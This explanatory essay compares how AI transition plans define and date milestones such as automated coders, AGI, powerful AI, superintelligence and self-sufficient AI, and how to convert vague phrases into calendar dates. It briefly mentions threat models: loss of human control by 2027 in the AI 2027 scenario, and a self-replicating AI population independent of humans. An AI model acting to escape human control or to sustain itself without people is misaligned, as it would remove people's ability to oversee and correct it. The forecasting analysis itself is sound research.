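# Comparing the arrival dates in AI transition plans that define AGI, powerful AI and superintelligence differently

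## Why two plans that name the same year may disagree

A transition plan is a published proposal for how companies, governments or humanity should get through the arrival of artificial intelligence (AI) that matches or exceeds people. AI companies, research groups, campaigners and academics write these plans, and most plans give a year, or a phrase such as "this decade", for the event they are preparing for. That event is a milestone, meaning a defined level of AI capability or use that someone could date when it first occurs. The year is the milestone's arrival date, which nobody knows in advance. Plans use quite different milestones, including AI that takes over all the coding at an AI company, AI that carries out research without human help, artificial general intelligence (AGI, a term with no agreed definition), and superintelligence, which usually means AI much better than the best humans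 at virtually all cognitive tasks.

### A claim of agreement

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional company automates its own research and has AI that outdoes all humans at all tasks by the end of 2027. Max Harms responded the same month in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to be lethal if anyone builds it soon. Harms is a researcher at MIRI but was giving his own views. He wrote that the scenario's timeline to transformative AI seemed "pretty close" to what the heads of the leading companies expect, at least Dario Amodei of Anthropic and probably Sam Altman of OpenAI. He said it was also close to the aggregate opinion on Metaculus, a forecasting website, and Manifold, a play-money prediction market.

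These people were predicting different events. The scenario's numbers come from *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which estimates when the leading company will have a "superhuman coder" in-house, meaning AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. This definition covers only coding, so people may still choose what to research. The best-known Metaculus question is about the "first general AI system". Its criteria, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies, include assembling a model car and passing a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to expose the machine. Manifold's *AGI When?*, the market behind the large clock on that site's AI page, requires only a demanding Turing test. Amodei uses the term "powerful AI", which has its own definition, and Altman has talked about both AGI and superintelligence.

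Harms acknowledged that the comparison was "apples-to-oranges", because a superhuman coder is not AGI, but he set the difference aside for the moment. His market graphs peaked in or at the very end of 2027 and had their midpoint in 2031. He judged that the forecast from FutureSearch, a firm that contributed to the scenario's numbers, roughly matched the markets, and that Eli Lifland's was somewhat earlier. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch replied that this was broadly right, though the market timeline was "hard to interpret" for the same reason. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz put his firm's median for the superhuman coder at January 2032 inside the forecasting model, and at November 2033 once he and his colleagues allowed for things the model left out.

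How much does the caveat cost? Quite a lot, if AGI is harder than coding.

If AGI comes after the coder, then FutureSearch, which expects the coder in 2032 or 2033, must expect AGI later still, and its forecast is later than the markets'. But a machine might pass for human over two hours of chat and still be unable to replace the best engineer at an AI company. In that case the markets' event comes first, and the two forecasts could be consistent. We can't tell which of these is true from the years alone.

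### Timelines, takeoff, and what a single year leaves out

Forecasters use "timeline" for the time until a milestone arrives and "takeoff" for the period from something like AGI or fully automated coding to vastly superhuman AI. Two people can agree on a timeline but disagree about takeoff. Both may expect automated coding in 2027, while one expects superintelligence within the year and the other in the 2040s. Harms noted that participants in the markets were less convinced that superintelligence would follow at once, as it does in the scenario.

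A forecast of either kind is a spread of probabilities over many years, and a single year is a summary of that spread. Suppose that at the start of 2026 a forecaster gives these chances for some milestone (the figures are invented):

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Cumulative probability by year's end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 18% | 26% |
| 2028 | 13% | 39% |
| 2029 | 9% | 48% |
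| 2030 | 7% | 55% |
| Later or never | 45% | – |

Cumulative probability is the chance that the milestone has arrived by a given date. The median date is when this chance reaches 50%, here some time in 2030. The modal year is the single most likely year, here 2027 (assuming no later year gets as much as 18%). So this forecaster can call 2027 the most likely year and also give a 74% chance that the milestone won't arrive by the end of 2027.

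Real forecasts have a similar lopsided shape. One copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* shows a 25% chance by June 2027, 50% by November 2031 and 75% by April 2042. Harms explained the long tail by arguing that a scenario writer who always picks the most plausible next step leaves out wars, tariffs and new laws. Each is unlikely on its own, but such surprises can slow things down more than they can speed them up. He put the loss of human control at the end of 2027 in the modal story and around 2030 or 2031 in the median story.

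In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland complained that the Washington Post had compared the group's old mode, 2027, with the new median of Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when the scenario came out and December 2030 in January 2026. His median therefore moved by roughly two and a half years. Measuring from 2027 adds about another year, but only because it compares a mode with a median.

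### The plans and positions

The comparison uses dates from eleven plans and positions. Some are full proposals, and others are forecasts or arguments that people cite alongside the proposals.

- Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, sent the White House a policy submission in March 2025 urging the US government to prepare for powerful AI.
- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has spread its position over many public statements, which include a goal of building an automated AI researcher.
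- Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on technical AGI safety and security sets out how the company means to prevent misuse of very capable AI and keep such systems from acting against their developers' intentions.
- *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that AGI is close and that the US government will end up running the project to build it.
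- *AI 2027* aims at predictive accuracy, and its authors expressly deny that it is a recommendation.
- AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, is the same group's recommendation: the US and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence until 2040.
- *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, proposes a twenty-year ban on building superintelligence while governments construct the institutions to handle it.
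- *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, asks governments to block AGI and superintelligence with limits on computing power and to favour AI that remains a tool.
- *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI.
- MIRI calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.
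- *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, treats AI as a technology that will spread through the economy over decades, and rejects superintelligence as a basis for policy.

### What has to match

Two dates from this list are comparable only if they refer to the same milestone, cover the same calendar window, are the same kind of date, carry the same condition, and were stated on the same day.

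The most obvious source of disagreement is the milestone, including what counts as reaching it. The Information reported that Kalshi and Polymarket, two prediction markets, were pricing the chance that OpenAI would announce AGI, while traders on Manifold were betting on when AGI would arise. These dates can differ because a company may announce AGI before it has it, or have it and not say so. Other differences in what counts as arrival matter less. Lifland and Jurkovic date the coder from its development inside a company, whereas a related Metaculus question, *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*, counts from the day somebody publicly describes the system. But Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that the lag between internal and public systems is only about 1.2 months, with an 80% interval from a week to six months.

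The calendar window is the span of days that the wording covers. "2030" covers twelve months, so when Lifland plotted his and Kokotajlo's past forecasts, he treated a bare year as the middle of that year. On that reading, Kokotajlo's "end of 2029" is only six months before a plain "2030". Vaguer phrases cover a longer span. *AI 2027* opens by noting that three company heads had predicted AGI "within the next 5 years", and the dates of that window depend on when each of them spoke.

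By kind of date is meant what the author was doing with it.

The AI Futures Project alone uses three kinds of date. In *AI 2027*, 2027 is the year of the scenario, and was the year its authors considered most likely. In *AI 2040*, 2040 is the year to which the group wants governments to delay superintelligence, and 2030 is when superintelligence would have arrived in that story without government intervention. A reader who took both titles as forecasts would wrongly conclude that the group had moved its prediction by thirteen years.

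A forecast's conditions are easy to miss because they tend to appear in an opening line that people rarely quote. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no large catastrophe, no slowdown imposed by governments or the companies themselves, and no serious disruption of supply chains. Their final figures then adjust for geopolitics and the wider economy, so it is unclear how much these assumptions still apply. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) gives forecasts that hold only if development goes "as fast as is technically feasible". The Metaculus question has no such condition, so a treaty that delayed AGI by ten years would make the answer later. A forecaster who thinks such a treaty is likely could give very different years for the two questions without contradicting themselves.

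It matters when a forecast was made because forecasters change their minds, sometimes by decades. In Lifland's reconstruction, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was about 2070 in 2018, 2030 by November 2020, 2027 from late 2022, and December 2030 by January 2026. The title *AI 2027* also reflects an older view. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the story's pace was similar to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, but that median had moved to 2028 by publication. Crowd forecasts change too, and the Metaculus question that once stood at November 2031 stood at June 2033 in a later copy with the same title and more forecasters.

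People often count how many well-informed people say "2027", but the dates they count can refer to different events, and not all of them are forecasts. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) groups dates this way in passing when it says that Anthropic and OpenAI "say things like 2027 and 2028". Anthropic's date is an expectation for powerful AI, while OpenAI's best-known date from that period, 2028, is a target for an automated researcher. The year in *AI 2027* is a mode for the superhuman coder, and none of the forecasters who published a median for that event had a median of 2027: Jurkovic's was 2028, Lifland's 2030 and FutureSearch's 2033.

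Comparing only the years can also make plans that agree seem to disagree. In April 2025 Lifland's median was 2030 for the superhuman coder and 2031 for AGI, because he allowed a year to get from one to the other. If two people's plans had each given one of these dates, this comparison would have suggested a one-year disagreement, even though both dates belong to the same forecast.

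## The milestones that plans date, and which imply which

Whether one milestone can arrive without another depends on how each is defined. Definitions differ in how many kinds of task the AI must do, whom it must match and how long it must work alone. Some also consider speed, number of copies or cost, and a few include physical work. Most require only that the AI be able to do the work, but at least one requires that people have already put it to use.

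### Coding and AI research

AI Futures Project has largely stopped using the word AGI in its forecasts, except as a loose label for a bundle of milestones that it defines separately. The easiest of these is the automated coder, which can take over all the coding at a company trying to build AGI. In the thought experiment that defines this milestone, the company loses its human coders and the AI gets 5% of the company's computing power (compute). The AI qualifies if the work goes as fast as it would with those coders and no AI. Because the test compares AI alone with people alone, it leaves open that the two together might do better than either. A company could therefore pass this milestone and go on hiring engineers, even though the group's short description of it is "full automation of coding".

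The superhuman coder in *AI 2027* has to do far more than an automated coder. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) requires that the company could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents (copies of the AI that work by themselves) as it has human researchers. Each agent must also finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder. For a company with 100 researchers, this means 3,000 agents with the coding output of 90,000 top engineers. An AI that could replace every coder, but only at their pace, would be an automated coder and not a superhuman one.

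Kokotajlo and Lifland expect elite human scientists to keep choosing the experiments and interpreting the results while they direct large teams of AI coders. Their superhuman AI researcher takes over the choosing and interpreting too. It does the job of the best human AI researcher, again 30 times faster and with 30 times the numbers. When AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in December 2025, it kept the name but dropped both multipliers. The AI must now use 1% of the company's compute to match a staff whose members are all as skilled as the best researcher, and it must also qualify as an automated coder. The group's 2025 dates for a "superhuman AI researcher" therefore refer to a harder milestone than its 2026 dates do.

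Both versions also have a superintelligent AI researcher, whose lead over the best human researcher must be twice the best researcher's lead over the median one. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the lead in doublings of skill. If the best researcher's labour is worth four times the median's, which is two doublings, the AI needs four more doublings and must be worth 16 of the best. The later model uses standard deviations, which express how far someone is from the middle of a group:

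*AI's score − best human's score = 2 × (best human's score − median human's score)*

If the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median, the AI must be nine above. No company employs anyone that exceptional, so the group imagines drawing researchers without limit, for instance from parallel Earths, and finding where the AI would rank among them. Nobody could run this test, but it gives "vastly better" a meaning. It also means the standard is lower in a field where the best people are only slightly ahead of the rest.

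OpenAI's two research milestones are much looser. Altman introduced them in October 2025 as an "intern-level AI research assistant" and a "legitimate AI researcher", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the intern as working under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. It doesn't specify how much help the AI may have. OpenAI says it has built the intern, yet reports that more than half of its agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention, so by its own reading an intern doesn't have to work alone.

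OpenAI's automated AI researcher is a system that can work "under human supervision to further progress on deep learning and alignment" (alignment is the problem of getting AI to act as its developers intend). This definition sets no level of human performance that the system must match. Others use the same phrase for AI that does research without human help, and AI Futures Project's superhuman researcher makes every human researcher obsolete. A system that worked like a competent junior colleague could meet OpenAI's definition and still be far from making human researchers obsolete.

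### AGI and powerful AI

AGI used to include physical work. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1970 that machines would soon be able to grease a car, and a later test, often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, was whether a machine could make coffee in a stranger's home. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that common definitions dropped physical work once it was obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

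OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, is a partial exception. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which doesn't exclude building houses or nursing. "Most" might refer to tasks, hours or wages, and "humans" might mean average workers or the best in each trade. The plural "systems" seems to allow a collection of specialised machines.

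These gaps cause disputes. The writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. At the start of 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, disagreed in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, partly because the model couldn't run a vending machine at a profit. Anyone could already try the model, so they can't have been disagreeing about the future.

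OpenAI's contract with Microsoft reportedly contained a financial definition of AGI too. METR's *AGI*, a short briefing, puts the threshold at $100 billion in profits, while *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of Aguirre's plan *Keep the Future Human*, puts it at $100 billion in revenue. Profits can't exceed revenue, so OpenAI would reach the revenue threshold first, perhaps by years. METR itself counts a system as AGI if it automates the great majority of non-physical work as well as an expert would, including complex projects that last months.

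In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed grading general systems as emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso or superhuman, instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. Emerging AGI equals or slightly beats an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and ChatGPT already qualified. Superhuman AGI outperforms everyone. In its 2025 safety paper, the company prepares for "exceptional AGI", which corresponds to the virtuoso level and performs at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. This threshold is imprecise because, as Scientific American pointed out, the 2023 proposal doesn't specify which tasks to test, how many of them make a system general, or how to establish the human benchmark.

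AI Futures Project's closest equivalent to AGI is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It also has a test: given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, the AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US. It needn't do them all at once, but half of the country's AI compute must be enough for it to do any 10% of them, so an AI that matched every expert but needed too much compute would fail.

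Aguirre defines "full" AGI as AI that can do essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and can learn new skills, without needing help or oversight. He stresses that no human has this kind of intelligence, though large collections of top experts would if they could be combined. This definition is close to TED-AI, even though it sounds much more demanding. No single person is a top expert at everything, so any AI that matches the experts in nearly every field already resembles a collection of them. Keep the Future Human also defines a "weak" AGI at the level of an average person and lists OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 as examples, so AGI in that sense had arrived before Aguirre published.

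The term "powerful AI" in Anthropic's policy submission comes from Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which summarizes it as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The essay describes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can use everything available to a remote worker, and completes tasks that take hours, days or weeks. It has no body but can control existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The computing resources used to train it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

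### Superintelligence and self-sufficient AI

AI Futures Project defines superintelligence with the same doubled gap that it uses for researchers, applied to virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI's lead over the best human must be twice the best human's lead over the median professional. To keep the median from depending on who enters a profession, the group calculates it as if everyone who took the SAT, the American college admissions test, had trained for the job. The earlier definition, in *AI 2027*, covered "every" cognitive task rather than "virtually all". A single skill that AI can't master could therefore delay superintelligence indefinitely under the earlier definition but not under the later one.

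Keep the Future Human defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms collective human expertise across all domains. Aguirre allows this advantage to come from generality, quality, speed or something else, so a system might qualify by running very fast in many copies. AI Futures Project's definition depends on quality, so a million copies of a merely excellent expert wouldn't meet it.

In a 2023 statement on governing superintelligence, OpenAI described it as future AI dramatically more capable than even AGI. This description has all the ambiguities of the Charter's definition of AGI, and "dramatically" is also vague. *A Narrow Path* has a different problem, because its ban on superintelligence must take effect before superintelligence exists. Its proposed rules would stop AI systems from reaching superhuman level at general tasks and would forbid AI that improves AI. There would therefore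 be no superhuman AI researcher during the plan's twenty years without superintelligence.

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed a different kind of milestone, self-sufficient AI. She defines it as a population of AI systems together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that sustain them. If every human suddenly died, these AIs could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely. They would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon and then into chips, and replace whatever wore out.

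This milestone depends on use as well as ability. If people had AI that could run every power plant but kept running the plants themselves, the AI would not be self-sufficient. Cotra regards this dependence on use as an advantage, because she expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their operations as soon as they can. Someone who doubts this forecast will disagree with her about the date even if they agree about what AI will be able to do.

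In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra called an AI population that needs no humans "a pretty late milestone". She suggested weaker versions, such as one that needs only a thousand unskilled people with cameras on their heads and AI instructions in their ears. Lee thought tens of millions was more realistic, because if a robot can't do 1% of the work at a mine in Chile, a person has to be there to do it. He also doubted that robots would soon match the durability of a human body, or that AIs would have the unwritten knowledge that keeps chip factories running. None of these objections applies to milestones that cover only cognitive work.

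The table compares the definitions. A dash means that the definition sets no requirement. For superintelligence, the table includes only the two fullest definitions.

| Milestone | Tasks | Human standard | Working alone | Speed, copies and cost | Physical work | Capability or use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Coding at an AI company | The company's coders as a group | Yes | 5% of company's compute | No | Capability |
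| Superhuman coder | Coding for AI research | Company's best coder | Yes | 30 times the speed, 30 agents per researcher, 5% of compute | No | Capability |
| OpenAI's research intern | Well-defined research tasks | – | Under direction, tasks of up to a few days | – | No | Capability |
| OpenAI's automated AI researcher | Deep learning and alignment research | – | Under supervision | – | No | Capability |
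| Superhuman AI researcher (*AI 2027*) | All AI research | Best researcher | Yes | Same as superhuman coder | No | Capability |
| Superhuman AI researcher (later model) | All AI research | A staff made up of the best | Yes | 1% of compute, plus 5% for coding | No | Capability |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | All AI research | Best researcher plus twice the gap to the median | Yes | Same as the superhuman researcher in each version | No | Capability |
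| AGI (OpenAI's Charter) | Most economically valuable work | "Humans" | "Highly autonomous" | – | Not excluded | Capability, probably |
| Exceptional AGI (Google DeepMind) | Wide range of non-physical tasks | 99th percentile of skilled adults | – | – | No | Capability |
| AGI (METR) | Vast majority of non-physical work | Expert | Projects of months | – | No | Unclear ("automates") |
| Powerful AI (Anthropic) | Most relevant fields | Above a Nobel Prize winner | Hours to weeks | Millions of copies, 10 to 100 times the speed | Only through existing machines | Capability |
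| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Top experts | Whole jobs | Any tenth of US remote jobs on half of US AI compute | No | Capability |
| AGI (*Keep the Future Human*) | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Top experts in every field | No help or oversight | – | No | Capability |
| Superintelligence (AI Futures Project) | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Best human plus twice the gap to the median | Whole jobs | – | No | Capability |
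| Superintelligence (*Keep the Future Human*) | All domains | Collective human expertise | Yes | Speed can count towards it | No | Capability |
| Self-sufficient AI | Everything needed to survive and multiply | – | Indefinitely, with no people | A growing population | Yes | Use |

### Which milestones imply which

Milestone B implies milestone A if nothing could meet B without also meeting A. In that case A can't arrive after B, so the chance that A has arrived by any given date must be at least as high as the chance that B has. A forecaster whose median date for A is later than their median date for B has made a mistake.

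If one milestone implies another, the implied one can't arrive later, but the gap between them can be any length, including zero. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that the superhuman coder can't come after their superhuman researcher, because coding is part of research. They give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman researcher, because coding might be the last skill that AI lacks.

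These are the implications that seem to hold among the definitions above, with an arrow from each milestone to the one it implies:

- Superintelligent AI researcher (*AI 2027*) → superhuman AI researcher (*AI 2027*) → superhuman coder → automated coder
- Superhuman AI researcher (*AI 2027*) → superhuman AI researcher (later model) → automated coder
- Superhuman AI researcher (later model) → OpenAI's automated AI researcher → OpenAI's research intern
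- Superintelligence (AI Futures Project) → TED-AI → exceptional AGI
- TED-AI → AGI (METR)
- Superintelligence (*Keep the Future Human*) → AGI (*Keep the Future Human*) → TED-AI, if we ignore TED-AI's limit on cost

This is a partial order, meaning that some pairs of milestones have a fixed order and others don't. Milestones that share a name can also have different implications. Under its later definition, the superhuman researcher implies the automated coder but not the superhuman coder, because it no longer has to be 30 times faster than anyone. Kokotajlo and Lifland's argument that the superhuman coder can't arrive after the superhuman researcher holds only for the definitions in *AI 2027*.

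The list also has one set of milestones for AI research and another for general ability, and the two are only weakly linked. A superhuman AI researcher might be bad at law or at designing buildings, so it doesn't imply TED-AI. An AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks could presumably do AI research, but it might need more than 1% of a company's compute to replace the company's researchers. Most people would expect the superhuman AI researcher to come first, as it does in AI Futures Project's sequence of milestones, but the definitions don't require that order. The *AI 2027* definition of superintelligence does connect the two sets, since "every cognitive task" includes AI research.

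Charter AGI and TED-AI are the most important pair without a fixed order, because so many people would call both of them AGI. An AI that equals the best lawyers, mathematicians and programmers but can't control a robot well enough to install a boiler would be TED-AI. It wouldn't be Charter AGI if more than half of economically valuable work involves handling things or being physically present. Conversely, a range of cheap machines might drive, build, clean, answer phones and keep accounts better than the people who do those jobs today, yet all be useless at original research. Together they might do most of the economically valuable work, which would make them Charter AGI, but they wouldn't be TED-AI because they would be nowhere near matching top experts at virtually everything. A forecaster can therefore put either milestone first without contradiction.

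A plan can place economic milestones years before superintelligence. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of the scenario. AI is presumably doing most economically valuable work by then, about five years before superintelligence arrives.

Self-sufficient AI fits neither set of milestones. Superintelligence doesn't imply self-sufficiency, because the first superintelligence might at first still depend on people to keep the power on. Lee suggested to Cotra that AI could in theory make all of a society's high-level decisions, with people following instructions through earpieces, a decade or longer before robots could do everything people do. Self-sufficiency doesn't strictly imply TED-AI either, because AIs with no humans around would have no need to write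 good novels or counsel the bereaved. In practice, though, self-sufficiency would take an enormous range of skills, and Planned Obsolescence argues that sustained growth would eventually need science far beyond the human frontier. It's therefore reasonable to expect self-sufficient AI to arrive late, though this isn't logically guaranteed.

### Placing powerful AI

Anthropic's milestone is the hardest to place, since Amodei's description combines modest requirements with extreme ones. "Most relevant fields" is narrower than TED-AI's "virtually all cognitive tasks", but millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed go well beyond it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, tried to make the description testable in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. He inferred that powerful AI should be able to do three things:

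1. Automate AI research and development fully or almost fully, so that progress without people is at least about as fast as it would be with human labour. The AI may occasionally ask how to settle a trade-off.
2. Automate nearly all the scientific research and development that people could do remotely, at most companies or laboratories in most of the relevant fields, once it has enough context. It has to be able to do this for any one such organisation and not for all of them together.
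3. Automate the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. Again the AI needn't do them all at once, but Greenblatt thinks Amodei's figures imply enough copies for a substantial share of this work in the US, perhaps more than a quarter.

These are Greenblatt's inferences, and he invited corrections. Two of his choices matter a good deal. The first concerns tasks that take "hours, days, or weeks", which he notes could mean the time a person would need or the time the AI spends working. The second reading is far more demanding, because an AI working alone for one week at 10 to 100 times human speed does between ten weeks and nearly two years of human work.

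The other choice is whether to assume that an AI smarter than any one Nobel Prize winner also has the variety of thinking found among a company's staff. If it doesn't, it could take over any single job but would still need plenty of human help to take over a whole laboratory, and the first two tests would be too strict. Greenblatt rejects this reading because it fits badly with "a country of geniuses". He's probably right, since the phrase suggests people with different ideas, but his first two tests rely heavily on a slogan.

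Redwood Research places powerful AI halfway between *AI 2027*'s superhuman AI researcher and a "superhuman remote worker", which would outperform people at remote jobs in general. In the *AI 2027* scenario, that halfway point falls in September 2027, only one month after the superhuman researcher and three months before superintelligence.

But these milestones are only months apart in the story because AI is doing the research by then, so the dates are a poor guide to how much the milestones differ in ability. Kokotajlo and Lifland also estimated how long each step would take if only humans worked on it with a fixed amount of compute. Their medians were 19 years from the superhuman researcher to the superintelligent one, and another 95 years from there to superintelligence. These are guesses with very wide error bars (the 80% interval for the second step runs from 2.4 to a million years),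 but Kokotajlo and Lifland clearly thought the differences in ability were vast.

Judging by the definitions, it makes sense to treat Anthropic's date for powerful AI as a date for a demanding kind of AGI. Powerful AI has to exceed the best humans, but neither Amodei's description nor Greenblatt's tests require a wide margin. It could pass all three tests without coming close to the doubled gap in AI Futures Project's definition. Each copy would be roughly as capable as TED-AI, but neither milestone implies the other, because powerful AI may be weak in a few fields and TED-AI may be slower and run in fewer copies.

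Keep the Future Human is the exception. Aguirre's "bare baseline" for superintelligence is many AGIs that are each much more capable than a top expert, run at 100 times human speed and coordinate extremely well. He mentions Amodei's country of geniuses in a footnote. Aguirre's AGIs are somewhat stronger than Amodei's geniuses have to be, but he counts speed towards superintelligence, so a system that Anthropic would call powerful AI could be very close to what he wants governments to block as superintelligence.

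## Turning phrases such as "this decade" into calendar dates

Company leaders often date their milestones with phrases such as "this decade", "a few thousand days" or "two to three years", so anyone who compares plans has to work out the dates. This takes four steps:

1. Fix the day of the statement. The day that counts is the one on which the person spoke or published, even if a newspaper repeated the remark much later.
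2. Compute the earliest and latest dates that the words allow. If a phrase has two ordinary readings, keep both. Some phrases fix only one end of the window: "by 2030" has a latest date but no earliest one, and "as soon as 2026" has an earliest date but no latest one.
3. Read the verb for its strength. "Could", "expect" and "will" make very different claims about the same window.
4. Record the milestone in the speaker's own words, along with any definition they give.

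Converting a phrase into a date depends on quoting the phrase correctly, so it helps to check every quotation against the page where it first appeared.

### "This decade"

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team that would work on controlling AI much smarter than people. The announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), says, "While superintelligence seems far off now, we believe it could arrive this decade."

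The date range starts on the day of the announcement. It ends on 31 December 2029 if "this decade" means the 2020s, as most people would assume, or on 31 December 2030 if decades are counted from year 1, since there was no year zero. The one-year difference hardly matters for a claim made more than six years ahead, but it does matter when we compare the phrase with a similar one.

The milestone is superintelligence. In a footnote, OpenAI explained that it chose this word over AGI "to stress a much higher capability level", so anyone who cites the sentence as OpenAI's date for AGI has the wrong milestone. (The announcement's four-year goal for solving the control problem is a separate date, for a piece of research.)

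OpenAI wrote only that superintelligence "could" arrive in time, which doesn't commit it to even odds. Someone who put the chance at 15% could honestly have written the same sentence. The words "we believe" add little, because OpenAI was stating a belief only in that possibility.

News reports reworded OpenAI's sentence almost at once. Engadget's *OpenAI is forming a team to rein in superintelligent AI* says superintelligence "could arrive before the end of the decade", which is close enough to the original. But DailyAI's *OpenAI plans to increase research efforts on "superintelligent" AI* (2023), published a day after the announcement, says it could possibly arrive "within a few years". In the 1960s, Wark asked US intelligence analysts what such expressions meant to them for *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*. The most common answer for "next few years" was two to five years,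 and most of the others chose something shorter. Even five years from July 2023 ends in July 2028, about eighteen months before the earliest possible end of OpenAI's window.

### "A few thousand days"

Altman (2024), in *The Intelligence Age*, published on his blog on 23 September, gave superintelligence a different kind of date. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*, quotes the words: "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)". The day of the statement is certain, so the rest is counting:

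| Days after 23 September 2024 | Date |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 16 March 2030 |
| 3,000 | 10 December 2032 |
| 4,000 | 6 September 2035 |

The date implied by Altman's "a few thousand days" depends on how many "a few" is. The most common answer in Wark's survey was two to four, though 28% of respondents refused to put numbers on the word. The range from 2,000 to 4,000 days spans almost five and a half years. Lockwood, who collects AI leaders' predictions by year, interprets Altman's phrase as "the shorter end of a decade", which fits 2,000 days better than 4,000.

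Altman's "a few thousand days" may or may not agree with his company's "this decade". When he wrote, the end of 2029 was 1,925 days away and the end of 2030 was 2,290. If the decade ends in 2029, even 2,000 days is too long by about eleven weeks. If it ends in 2030, 2,000 days fits, but 3,000 overshoots by nearly two years. A report that Altman had pushed superintelligence back would therefore be as well supported as a report that he had stuck to the earlier date.

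His phrase "It is possible" is also weak, no stronger than OpenAI's "could". The word "just" appears in Morris's headline but not in the quotation.

### How much a "could" is worth

Intelligence agencies had this problem long before AI companies did. In March 1951, American analysts concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellites "should be considered a serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls that a State Department official asked him what odds this meant. Kent had meant about 65%, but the official had assumed much less. Kent then asked the other members of the CIA board that had approved the text, and found that they had all agreed to the wording without noticing that their own estimates ranged from 20% to 80%.

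Kent proposed a fixed scale on which "probable" meant about 75%, and he treated "we believe" as a synonym for "probable". He grouped "could" with "possible" and gave these words no odds, reserving them for events that an analyst could neither rule out nor estimate.

Wark's survey tested how people in government actually read such words. He received replies from 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers, who chose a probability from 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 for each expression. Wark called it a consensus when at least 70% of respondents came within ten points of the most common answer. Among the analysts:

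| Word | Most common answer | Within ten points of it |
|---|---|---|
| Will | 100% | 91% |
| Expect | 80% | 64% |
| Believe | 70% | 55% |
| Could | 50% | 60% |

Only "will" passed. Wark recorded a range as its midpoint, so a person who thought "could" covered everything from 10% to 90% was counted as answering 50%. The figure for "could" therefore doesn't show that the word means even odds. Wark also tested some expressions in sentences from real intelligence documents. One sentence combined "we believe" with "there is a possibility", much as OpenAI combined "we believe" with "could", and only 43% of analysts came within ten points of the most common answer.

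A much larger set of answers comes from an online quiz by Adam Kucharski. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, analysed the replies of 5,174 people, who each assigned percentages to 19 phrases. The median for "could happen" was 40%, and the middle 80% of answers ran from 15% to 60%. "Likely" had a median of 75% and a narrower range, from 60% to 85%. The median for "will happen" was 100%. Kucharski reports in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that people split almost evenly when the quiz asked whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more probable.

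Most of these people were well-educated native English speakers, and the quiz had nothing to do with AI. Still, readers of AI forecasts probably don't agree with each other much more than intelligence professionals did.

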